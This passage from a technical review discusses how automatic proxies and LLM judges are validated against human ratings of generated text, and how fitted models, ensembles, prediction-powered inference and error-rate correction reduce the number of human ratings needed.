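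Other results are more reassuring. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), 23 people rated 296 texts from four steering methods and an unsteered model. Their ratings put all five in the same order as an LLM judge's did, which is unlikely to be chance. The judge was stricter about fluency, however.

Researchers often reuse an old validation for new methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) relies on judges from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. In the original check, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings, about the same as the 0.57 between people. But that check used five raters, 30 texts per rater and one layer of one model, so it can't show how well the judge rates texts from methods that developers later tuned to raise its scores.

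### How well the defences work

The most common defence is to grade with a different proxy from the one used for optimisation. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one score only for selection, grades with five others, and adds human ratings for English–Japanese. This removes the most direct interference, but two proxies trained on similar data can make the same errors. Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with one classifier and graded the results with another, Perspective, whose agreement with people still fell.

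Pombal and colleagues measured how well this defence works. For pairs of systems that included Tower-v2, COMET had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.828, even though it had chosen that system's translations. Three other learned scores reached 0.820 to 0.822, so replacing COMET with any of them brought no improvement. The character-matching score chrF is less closely related to COMET but reached only 0.596, so a held-out proxy has to be accurate as well as independent.

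Their own correction, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET scores from several other scores on translations that COMET did not select. It then replaces the inflated COMET scores with its predictions. Its accuracy was also 0.828 over all pairs, and on pairs of strong systems it was 0.685, compared with COMET's 0.678. Other combinations of scores and training systems reached as high as 0.866, but the researchers compared many combinations on the same test data, so the best figure is probably too high.

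Fresh human ratings are the most dependable defence, because they revealed the problem both at WMT and in the detoxification study. They have to be ratings of outputs produced after the optimisation. A random sample may contain too few of the highest-scoring texts, where errors are concentrated. Welbl and colleagues therefore included more of these texts and weighted the ratings to correct the averages. To reduce the cost, Gao and colleagues combine a small set of human ratings with proxy scores for many more outputs from the same systems, using a method that keeps the proxy's bias out of the comparison.

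Adversarial test items take less work to reuse, since people need to rate them only once. Pauli and colleagues used rewrites with planted errors to expose a weakness in similarity scores that had not shown up with ordinary system outputs. But the items cover only failures that someone thought of in advance, and optimising a system may produce others. Evaluators can collect those by running best-of-n selection with a large n, asking people to rate the selected outputs, and adding the bad ones to the test set.

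## What use is a biased or weakly correlated proxy?

A proxy that is biased or agrees poorly with people can still be useful if evaluators keep collecting some human ratings. They can use those ratings to learn how the proxy's scores relate to human judgement, then predict ratings for other outputs. Or they can keep the average human rating as their estimate and use the proxy to make it more precise.

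### Predicting ratings from proxy scores

Jangra and de Wynter took the first approach in their ten-language study of style, factual accuracy, leakage and usability. Their 32 proxies were six string measures such as edit distance, five embeddings and 21 LLM judges. They used the string measures and embeddings to score style by comparing each rewrite with the sample whose style it was meant to imitate.

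For each language and quality, the researchers fitted every proxy to human ratings of about 200 rewrites. Three people rated each rewrite, and the researchers averaged their ratings, giving more weight to raters who agreed with the other two. They converted the proxy's scores to the human scale with a curve that preserved the order of the scores. They then trained a regression model of 300 partly random decision trees to predict the average rating from the converted score. They trained each model on four fifths of the rewrites and used it to predict the ratings of the remaining fifth.

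The test used the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings:

score = (MAE of a constant guess − MAE of the proxy) / (MAE of a constant guess − MAE of a human)

The constant guess is the average rating in the training data. The human error is the average distance between one person's rating and the weighted average of the other two. If the error is 1.2 for the constant guess, 0.8 for the proxy and 0.4 for a human, the proxy closes half of the gap between the constant guess and a human rater, so its score is (1.2 − 0.8) / (1.2 − 0.4), or 0.5.

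The table compares these scores with the raw correlations for style, both averaged over the ten languages.

| Proxy | Spearman's ρ with style ratings | Score after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE (general embedding) | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Verbatim overlap | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Edit distance | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.40 | 0.30 |
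| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

No proxy had an average correlation above 0.40 with the style ratings, and the highest correlations all came from LLM judges. After fitting, LaBSE and plain word overlap did better than every individual LLM judge. An evaluator choosing proxies by average correlation would have discarded both.

### Opposite signs cancel in an average

The averages were low partly because the sign of the correlation changed between languages. LaBSE's scores correlated positively with style ratings in most languages but strongly negatively in Frisian and Japanese. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.4 in six languages and −0.6 in the other four. The average is zero, although the proxy contains information about style in all ten. A model fitted separately to each language reverses the scores where the correlation is negative.

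Changes of sign explain only part of the difference between the two columns. Another possible reason is that Spearman's ρ measures only how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another increases. If people prefer rewrites that are moderately similar to the sample, ρ can be zero, but decision trees can still learn the pattern.

This also shows why a model has to be fitted to ratings of the same quality in the same language. An evaluator with no Frisian ratings would not know whether a high LaBSE score was good or bad in Frisian, and a model fitted to Greek could make every prediction worse. About 160 rated rewrites per language is a modest amount of training data, but the evaluator has to collect it again for each new language or quality.

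Fitting doesn't remove shortcuts either. A rewrite can score higher on word overlap with the style sample by copying the sample's content, so a system trained on the fitted score might learn to copy.

### Why scores differ between languages

The score depends on the human raters as well as on the proxy. Here are three invented cases.

| Case | Constant guess | Proxy | Human | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
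| Starting point | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Raters agree less | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Ratings vary less | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

In the second case, the proxy predicts no better than before, but the human standard is easier to match. In the third, a constant guess is already fairly accurate, so any proxy can add little.

Both effects appear in the real data. The next table gives the raters' agreement on style (Krippendorff's alpha) and LaBSE's score after fitting.

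| Language | Agreement on style | LaBSE's score |
|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Frisian | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Greek | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Korean | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Slovenian | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Swahili | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Bengali | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| French | 0.95 | 0.17 |

Scores for style and usability tended to be lower where raters agreed more, with a Spearman correlation of −0.71. LaBSE's perfect score in Filipino therefore reflects low agreement among the raters as well as useful predictions. English scored zero partly because its style ratings varied so little. For factual accuracy and leakage, every proxy scored low in Bengali, Korean, French and English because between 84% and 94% of rewrites received the best rating.

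A score can exceed 1 because the proxy predicts the average of several raters, which is less noisy than one person's ratings. Uto made the same point about essays. In Japanese, the usability score exceeded 1 because one rater often disagreed with the other two.

Proxies are easier to compare across languages with these scores than with raw correlations, but interpreting them still requires looking at the raters' agreement and the spread of the ratings. The scores may also generally be slightly too high, because Jangra and de Wynter chose the regression method from 16 candidates based on its results on the same rewrites.

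### Combining weak proxies

An ensemble predicts the human rating from several proxies at once. It helps when each proxy contains information that the others lack. Suppose k proxies each have a correlation of r with human ratings and a correlation of c with one another. The best weighted sum of them has a squared correlation with the ratings of

R² = k × r² / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

With ten proxies at r = 0.3, the combined correlation is 0.57 if c is 0.2 but only 0.33 if c is 0.8.

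The table shows the fitted scores of several ensembles. Its first row gives the best single proxy for each quality among those that covered all ten languages.

| Proxies used | Style | Factual accuracy | Leakage | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single proxy | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| String measures and embeddings | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.74 | – |
| All LLM judges | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
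| All available proxies | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The gain was largest for style, where the full ensemble scored 0.78 and the best single proxy scored 0.43. To find out why, Jangra and de Wynter measured how much more of the variance in the ratings each proxy explained when added to another. On style, no proxy added more than about 0.1 on average, so the information was spread thinly across the proxies. On leakage, some judges added up to 0.35, and the ensemble behaved much like a single proxy.

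Reusing an ensemble requires new ratings, because the proxies it relied on differed between languages. The average of 0.78 also hides failures. In English, the ensemble of string measures and embeddings scored 0.00 for style, as did an ensemble of the judges with downloadable weights. The full ensemble is also expensive to run because it includes 21 language models. The string measures and embeddings cost far less, and their average of 0.58 for style was higher than any single judge's.

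### Correcting an average with a few ratings

An evaluator often needs only the average difference between two systems, not a prediction for every output. Human ratings of a random sample give an unbiased estimate of that difference, but the estimate is imprecise if the sample is small. A proxy can reduce the random error because it can also score all the unrated outputs.

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) introduced this idea to the evaluation of generated text by adapting control variates, an older technique for making simulations more precise. A more recent form is prediction-powered inference, which Gao and colleagues applied to comparisons of translation systems in their 2026 study of annotation savings.

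Suppose people have rated the outputs of systems A and B for L source texts, and the proxy has scored both systems on those texts and on U others. For each text, let d be B's lead over A in the human ratings and f its lead in the proxy's scores. With a bar for an average, the estimate is

estimate = d̄(rated) + λ × (f̄(unrated) − f̄(rated))

The weight λ determines how strongly the proxy adjusts the human average. Suppose B leads by 0.30 points in the human ratings. Its lead in the proxy's scores is 0.10 on the rated texts but only 0.06 on the unrated ones, which suggests that the rated texts happened to favour B. With λ = 2, the estimate of B's lead is 0.30 + 2 × (0.06 − 0.10), or 0.22.

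The estimate is unbiased because both groups of texts are random samples from the same population. The proxy's expected average lead is therefore the same in both groups, so the adjustment averages out to zero over many samples. A constant bias has no effect on the estimate. If the proxy added 0.50 to every score for B, the two leads would be 0.60 and 0.56, and the estimate would still be 0.22.

Strictly, this argument requires a λ chosen in advance. In practice, evaluators calculate λ from the ratings, which introduces a small bias. According to Chaganty and colleagues, this bias is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so it shrinks faster than the random error.

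### The best weight

If σ² stands for a variance, the variance of the estimate is

σ²(d) / L − 2λ × cov(d, f) / L + λ² × σ²(f) × (1/L + 1/U)

The first term is the variance of the human average alone. The second reduces it if λ has the same sign as the covariance, and the third is the noise that the proxy adds. The sum is smallest when

λ = cov(d, f) / (σ²(f) × (1 + L/U))

and the variance is then

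(σ²(d) / L) × (1 − r² × U / (L + U))

where r is the Pearson correlation between the human and proxy differences. When U is much larger than L, the proxy removes a share of about r² of the variance. It also saves the same share of the human ratings needed for a given precision.

If people rate 200 pairs of outputs and the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of the average difference is 1.2 / √200, or 0.085. If a proxy's differences have a correlation of 0.5 with the human ones, and the proxy also scores a very large number of texts that people haven't rated, the standard error falls to 0.085 × √0.75, or 0.073. With the proxy, 150 rated pairs give the same precision as 200 without it.

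The saving is smaller when there are fewer unrated texts.

| Unrated texts | Standard error with 200 rated texts | Ratings saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.085 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.079 | 12.5% |
| 800 | 0.076 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 0.075 | 23% |
| 20,000 | 0.074 | 25% |

Weak proxies help little because the saving in human ratings depends on the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.3 saves at most 9% of the ratings, and halving the number needed requires a correlation of 0.71. The sign doesn't matter, since a proxy that consistently gives worse texts higher scores gets a negative weight. A proxy uncorrelated with the ratings gets a weight near zero, which leaves the human average almost unchanged.

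### Savings on translation data

Gao and colleagues define the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio as the squared correlation averaged over all pairs of systems. They calculated it for every available proxy on six WMT datasets, each with 11 to 17 translation systems. The table shows the estimated share of ratings that a proxy would save.

| Dataset | Best proxy | Best reference-free proxy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
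| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 6.9% | 4.3% |

The best proxies would have saved only 9% to 19% of the ratings. On two datasets, the best proxy was a version of CometKiwi, which needs no reference text. An evaluator without references therefore loses some of the saving on most of these datasets.

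A metric's system-level correlation with human ratings is a poor guide to how many ratings it can save. On Japanese–English, BLEU's system-level Pearson correlation was 0.942, yet it would have saved only 1.6% of the ratings. BLEU ranked the systems in roughly the right order, but differences in its scores on single texts contained almost no information about differences in the human ratings.

Gao and colleagues also tested the method by resampling. They treated each fully rated dataset as the whole population, drew 20 to 200 texts as the rated sample and hid the human scores of 800 others. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size and compared the estimates with the true difference. The 95% confidence intervals based only on GEMBA, an LLM judge, were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference. After the correction, intervals using the same judge contained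 it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

The saving ratio also predicted well how many ratings a proxy would save. The researchers found how many rated texts each method needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two systems. Across the proxies in a dataset, the number of ratings saved correlated with the saving ratio at 0.86 to 0.99.

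One reason for the small savings is that proxies predict differences between systems less well than they predict individual scores. The average correlation with individual human scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.43, depending on the dataset, while the average correlation with differences ranged from 0.17 to 0.25. Some source texts are hard for every system, and a proxy can predict low ratings on them. Subtracting one system's score from the other's removes much of the effect of this shared difficulty.

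Rating both systems on the same texts is still the better design. Using separate texts raised the variance of the human-only estimate by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. On most datasets, this choice mattered more than the choice of proxy.

### Rater noise also limits the saving

Chaganty and colleagues estimated the average quality of one system at a time, and their formula shows the effect of noisy ratings. If ρ is the proxy's correlation with the outputs' true scores, the share of ratings saved, given enough unrated outputs, is

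saving = ρ² × variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of rater error)

A proxy reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction equal to its squared correlation with the noisy ratings. This fraction cannot exceed the reliability of a single rating, so if reliability is 0.5, even a perfect proxy removes the need for only half of the ratings. A perfect proxy can be used to rank the outputs, but the evaluator still needs the noisy human ratings to estimate their overall level.

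To test the method, Chaganty and colleagues collected about 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and answers to questions. The proxies compared these outputs with reference texts by word overlap or by the similarity of sentence embeddings. Some were badly biased. For example, 56% of the distinct answers were correct but scored below 0.5 on a version of ROUGE, often because they were worded differently from the reference.

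The correction reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%. The researchers proved that, for given correlations and variances, no other unbiased method using the same ratings and scores could do better in the worst case. Larger savings therefore require a better proxy, more reliable ratings or further assumptions.

Changing the task can make human judgements more reliable. When workers rated the overall quality of a summary from 1 to 3, the variance of their errors was as large as the variance of the true scores. When they instead edited the summary to fix its faults, and the researchers measured the amount of editing, the ratio of error variance to true-score variance fell from 1 to 0.36. By the formula, a perfect proxy could then save at most 74%, up from 50%. But editing cost about $0.40 per summary, compared with $0.15 for rating, and the amount of editing doesn't measure quite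 the same thing as a reader's overall opinion.

A fitted ensemble can also serve as the proxy in this method, and a higher correlation would increase the saving. The evaluator should fit it on separate ratings. Otherwise, its scores will match people's ratings unusually well on the rated texts, making the comparison with the unrated texts unfair.

### When the correction is valid

The sample of texts that people rate has to be random. Suppose B leads A by 0.50 points on short texts and not at all on long ones, and half of the texts are short. The true average lead is 0.25. If people rate only short texts, the average lead in their ratings will be about 0.50, and the proxy can correct this only if its scores reflect the difference between short and long texts in the right proportion. The same error can arise when evaluators send people only the outputs that a judge has flagged.

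The rated and unrated outputs also have to come from the same population. Ratings of last year's system can't correct the proxy's scores for this year's, because the relationship between ratings and scores may have changed. If developers have optimised a system for the proxy, the method remains valid as long as people rate a random sample of the new outputs. The inflation in the proxy's scores then affects both groups and cancels out. But if the correlation between scores and ratings has fallen, the proxy saves fewer ratings.

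The standard significance test can be unreliable for small samples. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 20 rated texts and two equally good systems, it wrongly found a difference between the systems in 10% to 12% of cases when the correlation was 0.7, instead of the intended 5%. The test treats the estimated variances and covariance as exact. A permutation test that recalculated them for each permutation kept the error rate close to 5%, although it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

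The corrected average is unbiased only relative to the raters. If they overlook the wrong hour in the altered train message, the corrected average won't reflect that error. The correction also applies only to averages, so it doesn't make the proxy's score for any single output more accurate.

### Correcting from known error rates

When failures are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to estimate the failure rate efficiently. An alternative is to measure the proxy's error rates on a separate test set with plenty of failures, then use those rates to correct the share of outputs that the proxy flags.

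Rogan and Gladen described this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Gao and colleagues list several recent studies that use it for language models, including *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) by Lee and others. If f is the true failure rate, the proxy flags real failures at a rate equal to its recall and good outputs at its false-positive rate:

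share flagged = f × recall + (1 − f) × false-positive rate

Solving for f gives the formula used earlier for rare failures, in which the denominator is recall minus the false-positive rate.

That denominator makes the method risky with a weak proxy. If recall is 0.30 and the false-positive rate is 0.20, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged changes the estimate by ten points. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero. With a proxy this weak, prediction-powered inference gives it almost no weight, so the estimate stays close to the average of the human judgements.

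Error-rate correction works even if the share of failures in the test set differs from that in ordinary use, as long as the proxy's error rates on good and failed outputs are the same in both. Deliberately planted failures can break this condition because they may be easier to catch than real ones. Suppose 5% of outputs are failures, and the proxy wrongly flags 5% of good outputs and catches 60% of real failures but 95% of planted ones. It will flag 7.75% of outputs in ordinary use, and a correction based on the planted failures will put the failure rate at only 3.1%.
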